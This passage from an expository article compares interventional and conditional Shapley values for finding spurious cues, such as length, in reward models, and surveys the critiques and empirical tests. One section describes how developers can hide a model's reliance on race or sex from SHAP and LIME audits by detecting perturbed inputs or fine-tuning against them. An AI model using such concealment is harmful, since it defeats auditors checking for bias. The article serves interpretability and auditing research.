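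One objection is that some overwritten rows are unrealistic. A more serious difficulty is that a real reward model has no length column to overwrite, so the argument applies only to the extent that someone can change a text's length without changing anything else.

### What an interventional value leaves open

An interventional Shapley value of zero for one response does not show that the model ignores the cue. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define a feature as functionally irrelevant when the model's output can be written without it for every possible input, and they distinguish this from having no statistical association and from having no causal effect in the world. Model B scores length alone, yet length has an interventional value of zero for any response of average length. For the reward model r = 2q − l², which penalises unusual lengths, the value for length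 is 1 − l². This is zero for a response exactly one standard deviation longer than average, even though adding words to that response would lower its score. Analysts should therefore compute the values for many responses of different lengths.

A feature's interventional attribution depends on how common the feature is as well as on the size of its effect. Suppose a reward model adds one point for a bulleted list and one point for a heading, and 90% of responses have a list while 10% have a heading. For a response with both, the list gets 0.1 and the heading gets 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this kind of result as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable because a rare feature explains more of how this response differs from the average. Subtracting the list's attribution when it is absent, −0.9, from its attribution when it is present, 0.1, recovers the full one-point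 effect.

Heskes and colleagues point out that interventional values also represent only direct effects. If a confident tone leads writers to produce longer answers, but the reward model responds only to length, tone gets no credit. That would mislead someone who wanted to know how telling writers to sound confident affects scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the confusion between attributions and the effects of outside interventions a major source of misinterpretation.

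The method also examines only the trained model, so it cannot explain how the model came to use a cue. Model C might penalize length because annotators disliked padding, or because length acts as a suppressor variable. Length gets an attribution of −1 in either case, so a developer who wants to know the reason has to examine the training data or retrain the model on different data.

Finally, an interventional value doesn't show whether the dependence is acceptable. Datta and colleagues decline to make that judgement when they present their own measure. Their example is the use of standardised test scores in university admissions. Most people accept it, although the scores may stand in for protected attributes, and several universities have dropped them for that reason. Measuring how much the scores affect admissions decisions doesn't settle whether they should, and the same applies to the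 effect of length on a reward model's score.

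## The case for conditional attribution

To compute an interventional value for length, an analyst needs scores for responses that combine one answer's length with another answer's quality. Many of these combinations rarely occur. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.8, about 95% of real responses that are two standard deviations longer than average have a quality between 0.4 and 2.8 standard deviations above average. The interventional method draws quality from responses of every length, so about two thirds of its draws fall outside that range.

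This is harmless for a linear formula, which holds everywhere. A neural network's output on such inputs could be almost anything, because training never constrained it there and ordinary test sets don't cover it. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid interventional values. In their example, filling in a handwritten digit's missing pixels from other digits produces a jumble. Rozenfeld, who defends the interventional method, gives an example from tabular data. If a model's inputs include age and possession of a driving licence, the method may evaluate the model on a licensed driver under 16.

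### The best guess of the score

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, by Aas, Jullum and Løland, also supports the conditional method by pointing out that the conditional expectation predicts the model's output from the known features with the smallest average squared error. For example, Model C has weights of 3 on quality and −1 on length. For a response one standard deviation longer than average, the interventional v({length}) is −1, but real responses of that length score 1.4 on average, which is the conditional value.

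Aas, Jullum and Løland tested several ways of estimating conditional values on simulated data. With ten skewed, correlated features, the usual interventional calculation had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best conditional estimate. But they treated the conditional values as the truth, so this result is little evidence of which method is right. Janzing and colleagues treated the interventional values as the truth in their experiments.

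Their mortgage example does show how much the choice can matter in practice. They trained a model to predict default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, sorted correlated features into twelve groups, and added up the Shapley values in each. For one customer, whose correct attribution is unknown, the same group raised the predicted risk more than any other under the conditional method and lowered it more than any other under the interventional method.

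Frye and colleagues tested both methods on a problem whose right answer does not come from either formula. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the most credit. The interventional method failed to give them the most credit for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. The conditional method made far fewer mistakes.

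The interventional errors arose because combining features from a "0" point and a "1" point creates a new outlier, so the comparison cases were themselves abnormal. Outlier detection is close to the worst case for the method, because an outlier detector is designed to respond to unusual combinations. A reward model has a different purpose, but if it scores odd responses erratically, its interventional values will have a similar problem.

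### Hiding a dependence

A dishonest developer can exploit these unrealistic inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida to build a classifier that decided by race alone. They trained a second classifier to distinguish real records from records with filled-in values. Records it judged real went to the racist classifier, and the rest went to a harmless one that used an invented feature unrelated to race.

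When SHAP filled in missing features from ten typical records, it no longer ranked race first for 84% of the defendants. LIME, another method that perturbs inputs, was easier to mislead. The disguise also changed some decisions, as the combined classifier agreed with the racist one on only 91% of real records it had not seen in training. On a dataset about crime in US communities, SHAP never ranked the sensitive feature first, but agreement fell to 75%. This disguise would not distort exact conditional values, because they depend only on the classifier's behaviour on realistic records.

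Frye and colleagues hid a model's dependence on sex without a second classifier. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they overwrote the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. The new network's interventional value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

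The zero is accurate in that overwriting the sex column no longer changes the output. But men and women may still get different predictions, because correlated features can carry much of the same information. A developer could cause the same problem by accident if they penalise a reward model whenever overwriting length changes its score. The model's interventional value for length will then fall to zero, even if its scores for real responses hardly change.

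### The interventional side's reply

Rozenfeld replies that sparse data and poor extrapolation are practical problems that analysts can often at least partly fix, whereas the conditional method is wrong in principle because it treats correlation as causation. With two features, each conditional value is the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions. For model A, which scores quality alone, the usual response with q = l = 1 gets 2 points. Length gets 1.6 of them if length causes quality, and none if quality causes length. The conditional method gives length the average, 0.8, although the two assumptions can't both be true.

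This is a good objection to interpreting conditional values causally. But extrapolation can still be a serious problem even if it is a practical one, because nobody can check a neural network's extrapolated score against real responses when no responses of that kind exist.

The argument for interventional attribution is stronger for reward models, because training a language model against their scores can produce responses unlike those in the preference data. If a reward model gives an absurdly high score to a padded answer, its developer should want to know, even if no annotator ever saw such an answer. This argument applies only to responses that a language model could write. Analysts also need to examine the odd scores directly, because a Shapley value averages them with ordinary ones.

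The hidden biases are a bigger concern for an outside auditor than for developers who examine their own reward models, since those developers have no reason to fool themselves.

### Features the model never receives

Conditional attribution can also detect reliance on a feature that is not among the model's inputs. In the health-survey model described earlier, body mass index was not an input but received conditional credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to look for bias, since a model can still depend on a sensitive feature such as race through correlated inputs when developers leave the feature out. The omitted feature's interventional value is zero however the model uses those inputs.

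When Datta and colleagues removed gender from their classifiers' inputs, the output still correlated with gender. Someone who cares about how a classifier treats women needs to know that.

A reward model receives only text, so its inputs leave out many things an auditor might ask about, such as which language model wrote a response or whether the user is a native speaker. An analyst who has this information can add it as a feature and compute a conditional value. A large value would show that the feature helps predict the score even after allowing for some of the other cues.

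A conditional value would not show that the reward model uses the other cues as a stand-in for that feature. Waist size may predict death independently of body mass index, in which case body mass index gets credit only because the two are correlated. Likewise, if one language model writes better answers, its name will get credit even if the reward model judges only quality. Chen and colleagues also note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can find stand-ins. A conditional value is therefore a reason to investigate, and the next step is to compare responses of equal quality.

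### Finding genes with a sparse model

Chen and colleagues' other experiment is the best evidence that spreading credit among correlated features can be useful. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and picked 40 of the genes at random. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values.

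The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one at every point in the list, because a lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group and set the weights of the others to zero. If it keeps the wrong gene, the interventional method gives the right one no attribution, while the conditional method gives it some. That helps a biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory, but it would be a disadvantage for someone who wanted to know which genes the lasso used.

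Chen and colleagues also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a similar model that spreads weight among correlated features. Its interventional values identified more of the true genes than the lasso's interventional values did, and the overall results were similar to those of the lasso with conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours. The experiment therefore supports spreading credit among correlated features when the aim is discovery, but it gives little reason to use conditional attribution for this when changing the model is faster.

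Replacing the model is less useful for diagnosing a reward model. The biologist can replace the lasso because only the genes matter, but a developer who replaced the reward model would learn about the replacement instead of the model they wanted to diagnose.

### What "true to the data" means

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither method is best in general. They describe interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". Conditional values are still averages of the model's scores, and the data supply only the distribution of the missing features, so "true to the data" does not mean that these values reveal what annotators preferred.

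Suppose annotators care only about quality, so their preferences follow model A, but training goes wrong and produces model B, which scores only length. For the usual response, model B's conditional values are 0.8 for quality and 1.2 for length. The same calculation applied to the annotators' preferences gives 1.2 for quality and 0.8 for length. An analyst who used model B's values to describe the annotators would wrongly conclude that length predicted their preferences better than quality did.

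The gap would disappear for a perfect model. Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, the conditional value function becomes

v(S) = P( y | x_S )

This is the probability of the label y given the known features. They checked it with a survey of drug use, training a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from which of ten other drugs they had taken. They also trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional values of the single full model.

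The equivalent for a reward model would be score differences that match the annotators' log odds of choosing one response over the other. A developer who suspects spurious dependence is asking whether they match, so it makes no sense to assume that they do.

A claim about preference data therefore needs an attribution of the labels. As in the drug example, an analyst could fit simple models that predict the annotators' choices from each subset of cues, without using a reward model, and credit each cue with the average accuracy it adds. Comparing the result with a conditional attribution of the reward model's preferences, on the same pairs and in the same units, would show where the reward model differs from the annotators.

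### False associations with two features

Attributing the labels has a problem of its own. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, demonstrate it with a blood test for diabetes taken by patients who ignored instructions to skip breakfast. Blood glucose G depends on the carbohydrates C in the breakfast, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and on random noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

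In this example, breakfast has no connection with diabetes, yet the conditional Shapley value of a large breakfast is negative, as though eating one made diabetes less likely. For a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a light breakfast (C = 20), because little else could explain the reading, and about 21% after an average one (C = 60). The Shapley value reflects breakfast's use in interpreting the glucose reading, but it looks like an association between breakfast and diabetes.

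Glucose is a collider here, a variable with two separate causes. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes even if they are otherwise unrelated. Breakfast is also a suppressor variable, like the length penalty discussed earlier, because it removes irrelevant variation from the glucose reading. In another simulated example, Martin and Haufe found a negative conditional value for a high body mass index, although a high index was associated with more diabetes in the data.

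Preference data could easily have the same structure. Suppose annotators choose correct answers regardless of wordiness, and the number of details in an answer rises with both correctness and wordiness. Among answers with the same number of details, the wordier ones are then less likely to be correct. A conditional attribution of the choices would give wordiness a negative value, and an analyst might report that annotators dislike it.

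To avoid this, Martin and Haufe condition on the feature of interest but intervene on the others:

E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

Setting a patient's glucose by hand gives no information about what caused the original reading, so breakfast gets a value of zero. The calculation requires a causal graph of which variables affect which, and there is no agreed graph for preference data. Martin and Haufe also explain the target Y rather than a model's output. If a reward model had learned to subtract points for wordiness in this situation, a negative value would correctly describe the model but misdescribe the annotators.

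### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional attribution gives credit to cues the model ignores, and it is also hard to compute. It requires estimating how the missing features vary for every combination of known ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland found that averaging over similar cases worked well with up to about three known features. Beyond that, few cases are similar enough, and assuming a normal distribution worked better. A poor estimate can also fill in combinations of features that never occur, which is the problem conditional attribution is meant to avoid.

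Frye and colleagues offer two solutions based on neural networks. One generates plausible values for the missing features. The other learns the value function directly. It trains a second model g to predict the original model's output from the known features alone, by minimising the average of

( f(x) − g(x_S) )²

over real cases and random subsets S. The best possible g is the conditional expectation. On the drug survey, where exact values were available, the exact value function had an error of 0.0436. The direct method came very close at 0.0441, while the generator had an error of 0.0536. The direct method also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations.

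The direct method is particularly convenient for reward models because it uses only real responses, so nobody has to work out how to make an answer longer without changing its content. An analyst scores a collection of responses, records their cues, and fits g to the scores. However, the cues don't capture everything in a text, so the values add up to the best prediction of the score from those cues, which may be far from the actual score.

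### Staying near the data

Several researchers have looked for a compromise between the two methods. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) observes that interventional value functions "respect the model function, but not the data distribution", and that conditional ones generally require a lot of computation.

A compromise that draws the missing features as the interventional method does, but discards implausible combinations, again gives credit to unused cues. For the response two standard deviations longer than average, suppose the analyst keeps only quality values between 0.4 and 2.8. These values average about 1.05, so under model A the expected score given length is 2.1, and length gets about 1.05 points, compared with 0 under the interventional method and 1.6 under the conditional method. Weighting each combination by how often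 it occurs, rather than discarding some, gives the full conditional value.

Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent factors, for which the two methods agree. In the two-feature example, the analyst can replace length with excess length, u = l − 0.8·q, which is how much longer a response is than its quality would predict. Excess length is independent of quality, so every combination of the two is realistic. The score becomes (a + 0.8·b)·q + b·u. For the response with q = l = 1, excess length is 0.2, and both methods give the following values:

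| Model | Quality | Excess length |
|---|---|---|
| A, ignores length | 2 | 0 |
| B, scores length alone | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C, penalises length | 2.2 | −0.2 |

The value for excess length is correctly zero for model A and negative for model C. Dividing each model's value by 0.2 gives its original weight on length, which is 0 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. The quality column needs more careful reading, because model B appears to reward quality when it actually rewards the length that usually comes with it.

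The analyst could instead have kept length and replaced quality with excess quality. Length would then get 1.6 points from model A. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to choose between them based on the question being asked. Someone who asks whether a reward model favours long answers over equally good short ones should use excess length. They will need a good measure of quality, as they would for the regression on length and quality.

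A more cautious option is to make only small changes. At a correlation of 0.8, responses of the same quality differ in length with a standard deviation of 0.6, so changing a response's length by 0.1 leaves it fairly typical. In a linear model, the average change in score divided by 0.1 is exactly the weight on length. In a neural network, it is the local effect of length, which may differ between short and long responses. This method still measures the effect of an intervention and stays close to real data, but it can't predict the score of an answer padded to three times its usual length.

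## The case that neither score answers the question

A developer who suspects that a reward model relies on a spurious cue usually wants to know how an answer's score would change if that cue changed. Some critics argue that attributions are the wrong tool for this, whichever value function they use.

Suppose a reward model adds points for length, regardless of the answer's other features. The data contain five equally common lengths, and length is independent of the other features.

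| Words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points added | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Attribution to length | −2 | 0 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Effect of 100 more words | +2 | +2 | −1 | −2 | |

Length adds 2 points on average, and the attribution to length is the points it adds to a given answer minus this average. Because length is independent of the other features, the interventional and conditional methods give the same attribution. At 300 words the attribution is +2, but a longer answer would score a point lower. At 200 words it is 0, but 100 more words would gain 2 points.

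*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with a smooth curve, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed around 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the average score is 0, so the attribution is +2. This person might conclude that raising x further would help, but any change to x would lower the score.

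### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output:

Σ φ_j = f(x) − E[ f(X) ]

A method is linear if it treats the parts of an additive model separately. When the model is a sum of one function per feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. For additive models, the two properties together leave only one possible attribution:

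φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[ f_j(X_j) ]

This depends on the function's value at the input and its average over the data, but not on whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

Interventional Shapley values are complete and linear. So is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. Conditional Shapley values are complete, but they are not linear when features are correlated. For example, length received 0.8 points even though Model A gave it no weight. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional Shapley values out of their proof, although they expect a similar result to hold for them. The five-lengths example shows that conditional values can mislead in the same way.

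The theorem treats the analyst's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that changing a response's length by up to 50 words leaves its score the same, and the alternative that it changes the score by at least half a point. The analyst sees only the attributions for that response and may use any rule to decide, including one that involves a coin flip. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are calculated for whichever model makes the rule perform worst. The theorem states that

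specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An analyst who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. No rule based on the attributions can improve on that trade-off.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and adjusts its output elsewhere until the average gives the desired attribution. The same can be done with the five lengths:

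| Points at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words | Attribution at 300 words | Effect of 100 more words |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 3, 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 0, 2, 4, 5, −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 0, 4, 4, 4, −2 | +2 | 0 |

All three reward models add 2 points on average, so a 300-word answer gets the same attribution from each. The attribution can also change when a model's behaviour near 300 words does not. If the first reward model added 5 points at 100 words and 6 at 500, the attribution at 300 words would drop to zero, even though the points it adds between 200 and 400 words stayed the same.

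### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires at least one training example outside the range the analyst is asking about, because the proof adjusts the model there. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, since their slope is the same everywhere. With a linear model, an analyst can divide the interventional value β(x − μ) by x − μ and recover the weight exactly.

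The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so attributions could still be informative about most reward models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility with a family of very simple models. In one case, the model is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the feature x has a mean of 0 and a mean square between ½ and 1. At x = 1, the output is rising but the attribution is negative whenever a is between ½ and 2, so the attribution has the wrong sign for at least 29% of the models.

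The theorem also assumes that the analyst sees attributions for only one response. An analyst who has attributions at all five lengths can recover the curve by subtracting one from another. Between 300 and 400 words, for example, the attribution falls from +2 to +1, and the score also falls by 1. This works whenever the effect of length doesn't depend on the other features.

The theorem is also consistent with the earlier result that a nonzero interventional value, computed exactly, proves that the model depends on the feature somewhere. The third reward model in the table does depend on length, but not between 200 and 400 words. The analyst can't tell from the +2 where the dependence lies.

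In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that completeness, together with a requirement like the Dummy axiom, fully determines the attributions for any model that uses a single feature. They consider this too restrictive, so they drop completeness. In the simplest form of their alternative, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly. For a 300-word answer, this would be 4 points plus a constant, which still doesn't show whether the score is rising or falling with length. Plotting the attribution at every length would show this, so looking at more responses helps more than changing the axioms.

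### Experiments with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on five tabular datasets, including wine origins, credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and on three standard image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 test examples per network. For each feature they made 20 copies of the example, moving the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the network's output. They used these outputs as the ground truth for whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varies more than in 80% of comparison cases.

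They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using 40 different cut-offs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The attributions failed on direction partly because of how the test used them. Its rule was to predict that raising a feature would help whenever the attribution exceeded the cut-off. But even in a linear model, the attribution β(x − μ) has the same sign as β only when the feature is above average. For a feature distributed symmetrically around its average, the rule would do no better than chance. This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value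 lies below the minimum. This use of attributions is common, so the result is a fair warning. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

### Querying the model instead

Critics of both scores propose choosing a specific question and running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, the developer scores a 400-word version of the 300-word answer and sees the reward fall by a point.

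This can take few evaluations for a single feature. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the developer wants to detect any rise of 0.01 or more over a range of 0.05. If the output has risen by 0.01 at some point, it is still raised at every point less than 0.01 away, so five evenly spaced evaluations are certain to detect the rise. By comparison, the SHAP values in the tabular experiments took up to 50,000 evaluations per example.

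The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially when many features vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random evaluations would detect such a change roughly 90% of the time. If the largest change were in a corner of the range, the number would run into the millions. With reward models, it is also difficult to write the longer answer without changing anything else about it.

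Queries don't satisfy every critic of attributions either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists counterfactual explanations, along with both forms of SHAP, among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables. A query would reveal model C's length penalty even if the penalty only cancelled noise in the model's measure of quality, but a diagnosis of a reward model should reveal that penalty.

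### Shapley values as a measure of importance

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22" because the interventional one relies on unrealistic inputs and the conditional one needs a separate model of how features vary together. They also show that listing the same information twice changes the conditional values. For the usual response, model A's conditional values were 1.2 for quality and 0.8 for length. If the analyst lists both word count and character count, and the two are perfectly correlated, Kumar and colleagues' formula gives quality 0.93 points and the two length columns a combined 1.07, so length appears to matter more than quality.

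Other problems remain even when all the features are independent. Suppose a reward model multiplies quality by length, r = q·l, and both features average zero. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected score at zero, so each feature gets half of the final score. An answer with q = 2 and l = 0.5 scores 1, so each feature gets 0.5, even though one more unit of length would add 2 points and one more unit of quality would add only 0.5.

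*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can also credit a feature that is irrelevant to a particular prediction. For example, suppose a reward model gives every incorrect answer 0, and gives correct answers 0, 2, 4, 3 or 1 points according to the five lengths. Half the answers are correct at every length. For an incorrect 300-word answer, learning the length first raises the expected score from 1 to 2, while learning it second changes nothing. Length therefore gets the average of the two, half a point, although changing the length would not alter this answer's score. The Dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies only to features that don't matter for any input.

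Kumar and colleagues also question the uniqueness theorem that makes Shapley values attractive. The theorem relies on additivity, an axiom about sums of two games, and they quote game theorists who call this axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, one could give an equal share to every feature that contributes anything and still satisfy the other axioms.

Retraining causes a further problem. When quality and length are almost perfectly correlated, models A and B give nearly the same scores to real responses, so training could produce either one. A faithful ranking puts quality first for A and length first for B. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and rank every pair of features. An attribution therefore describes only one trained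 reward model, so developers have to recompute it after retraining.

### Planted artifacts

A different kind of test starts with a model with a known fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added an artifact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the artifact to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

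They tested four attribution methods that produce heatmaps of the pixels. None of them computes Shapley values, although Integrated Gradients shares the completeness property. When the image contained a tag and the model relied on it, the heatmaps usually highlighted the tag. But they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the similarity between each heatmap and a map marking only the tag was as follows, with 1 meaning identical:

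| Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The plain-gradient heatmap resembled the tag more closely when the model ignored the tag. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays, at 0.65 to 0.81 against 0.46 to 0.61. No method reliably revealed a dependence on blur.

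Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from spurious and normal models on images without the artifact, to imitate a developer who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the heatmaps gave no clear warning. That result is hard to interpret, because for three of the methods the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as mostly weak. The heatmaps differed, but the developer would not have known what the difference meant.

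They also asked 200 people to rate how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned one group about possible artifacts but not the other. With no explanation, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad heatmaps it was 3, so people became more doubtful but didn't reject the model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had been warned and who used TCAV, which tests a model's dependence on a concept the user names.

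Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They criticise the similarity measures, on which purely random heatmaps scored almost as well as ideal ones in a toy example. Their own measure replaces the human viewer with a classifier trained to tell from an explanation whether the model is spurious. For each artifact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models on images of simple shapes and set aside 30 of each for testing. Using heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one dataset and 99–100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it was almost always right even for images without the artifact, from classes unrelated to it, where people could see no sign of a problem.

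The heatmaps therefore contained the information, but the classifier learned to recognise it from dozens of models with the same artifact, and a developer who can train such models already knows what to look for. The study shows that better ways of reading heatmaps may be possible, but it doesn't show that a developer can find an unknown cue with current methods.

### From images to text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted special words into film reviews and online comments so that the words determined the label, then trained BERT, an early transformer model, and an LSTM, an older design, to classify the texts. In some versions one word was enough, while in others the label depended on two words appearing together or on their order. The classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on texts with these shortcuts, compared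 with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data, so they had clearly learned the shortcuts.

For BERT, 87–100% of the words ranked highest by gradient size were the planted ones. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its size cut this to 34–46%. Integrated Gradients ranged from 10% to 99%, depending on its settings and the shortcut. For the LSTM, the gradient-size method found only about half of the planted words in most tests. Attribution methods can therefore find word-level shortcuts in text, but a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for another.

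Bastings and colleagues tested cues made of words because highlights suit them, and they doubt that people could spot more abstract rules from a dozen highlighted words. Length and agreement with the user are abstract cues, since no single word makes an answer long. An analyst can list such cues as features instead, but the attribution then covers only the listed cues, and finding others requires a separate search. The false alarms in the image tests are also a reason to be cautious with text. A highlighted phrase is better evidence of what a reward model relies on if the highlight disappears for a model known to ignore that phrase.

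### A summary or a screen

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this and still find the scores useful. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that an explanation is a statistic of a function, much as an average is a statistic of a dataset. It discards most of the detail, but it is useful if it clearly relates to a question someone has. In the five-lengths example, the +2 has a clear meaning. The 300-word answer scores 2 points more than it would, on average, with a length picked at random from the data. That is a reasonable summary of how much its length helped, as long as readers don't take it to mean that writing more would raise the score.

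The defence is limited, since Bordt and colleagues think many attribution methods lack such an interpretation. The methods are all presented as measures of importance but give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues' examples of statistics with a clear meaning include counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change to get a different prediction.

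Attributions may be more useful for deciding what to test. Kumar and colleagues concede that Shapley values might help inform investigations, even if they don't answer specific questions directly. A developer with a dozen suspected cues could compute interventional values for a few hundred responses, average the absolute values for each cue, and directly test the cues with the largest averages. In the five-lengths example, the average is 1.2 points, so the developer would flag length even though its value at 200 words is zero. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the developer uses many responses and isn't trying to infer what happens near any one of them.

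A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, but a missed cue may never be tested, so the cut-off should be low. Averages can also hide rare cues. If a phrase appears in 1% of responses and adds 3 points, the average size of its attribution is only 0.06. A cue that appears in half the responses and adds 0.2 points would rank higher, with an average of 0.1. A language model trained against the reward model could learn to use the rare phrase in every answer, so the developer should also check each cue's largest attribution, which is 2.97 for the phrase and 0.1 for the common cue.

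## What can be changed in a text: words, attributes or activations

To test how a cue affects a reward model's score, an analyst needs a second response that differs from the first only in that cue. An attribute such as length can't be set directly in a text, as it could be in a table, so researchers have tried changing individual words, an attribute of the whole response, or the reward model's internal activations. The accuracy of an interventional measure depends on these changes, because if one alters something besides the cue, the measure includes the effect of both.

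### Words as features

The most direct way to apply Shapley values to text is to treat each token, a word or part of a word, as a feature. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* with the invented response "I like apples". They replace each omitted token with a mask symbol, and the reward model scores all eight versions.

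| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

The word "I" adds 0.3 points when it comes first, 0.4 after "like", 0.1 after "apples" and 0.4 after both. It comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and each of the other two cases accounts for a sixth:

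φ(I) = ⅓(0.3) + ⅙(0.4) + ⅙(0.1) + ⅓(0.4) ≈ 0.32

The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". Apart from rounding, the three values add up to the score of 2.1.

A response of k tokens has 2ᵏ masked versions, so Koo and colleagues use Owen values, which need only about k² evaluations. To compute them, they sort the tokens into groups and consider only the orders in which each group's tokens arrive together. They treat Owen values as equal to Shapley values, but Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, more accurately call them an approximation. If "I" and "like" form a group, the Owen values are 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20.

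Both papers use these values in reinforcement learning, not to find out what a reward model relies on. In reinforcement learning, a language model normally gets a single reward at the end of a response. Spreading that reward over the tokens, or over phrases or sentences in SCAR, gives the model earlier feedback on which parts helped. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses token influence scores for the same purpose.

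Training can tolerate a poor attribution. In SCAR, the pieces add up to the original score however the credit is divided, and Cao and colleagues prove that the best possible language model stays the same, although a poor division may slow learning. *Unlocking Token Rewards* further limits the effect of a poor attribution by giving every token in a reasoning step that step's reward as a baseline. In a diagnosis, however, the attribution is itself the result, so any error in it is an error in the diagnosis. For example, Koo and colleagues found that almost all their variants gave substantial credit to the token that ends the response. They suspect this is because the reward model learns to produce its score at that token. An analyst looking for cues would have to recognise this credit as an artefact.

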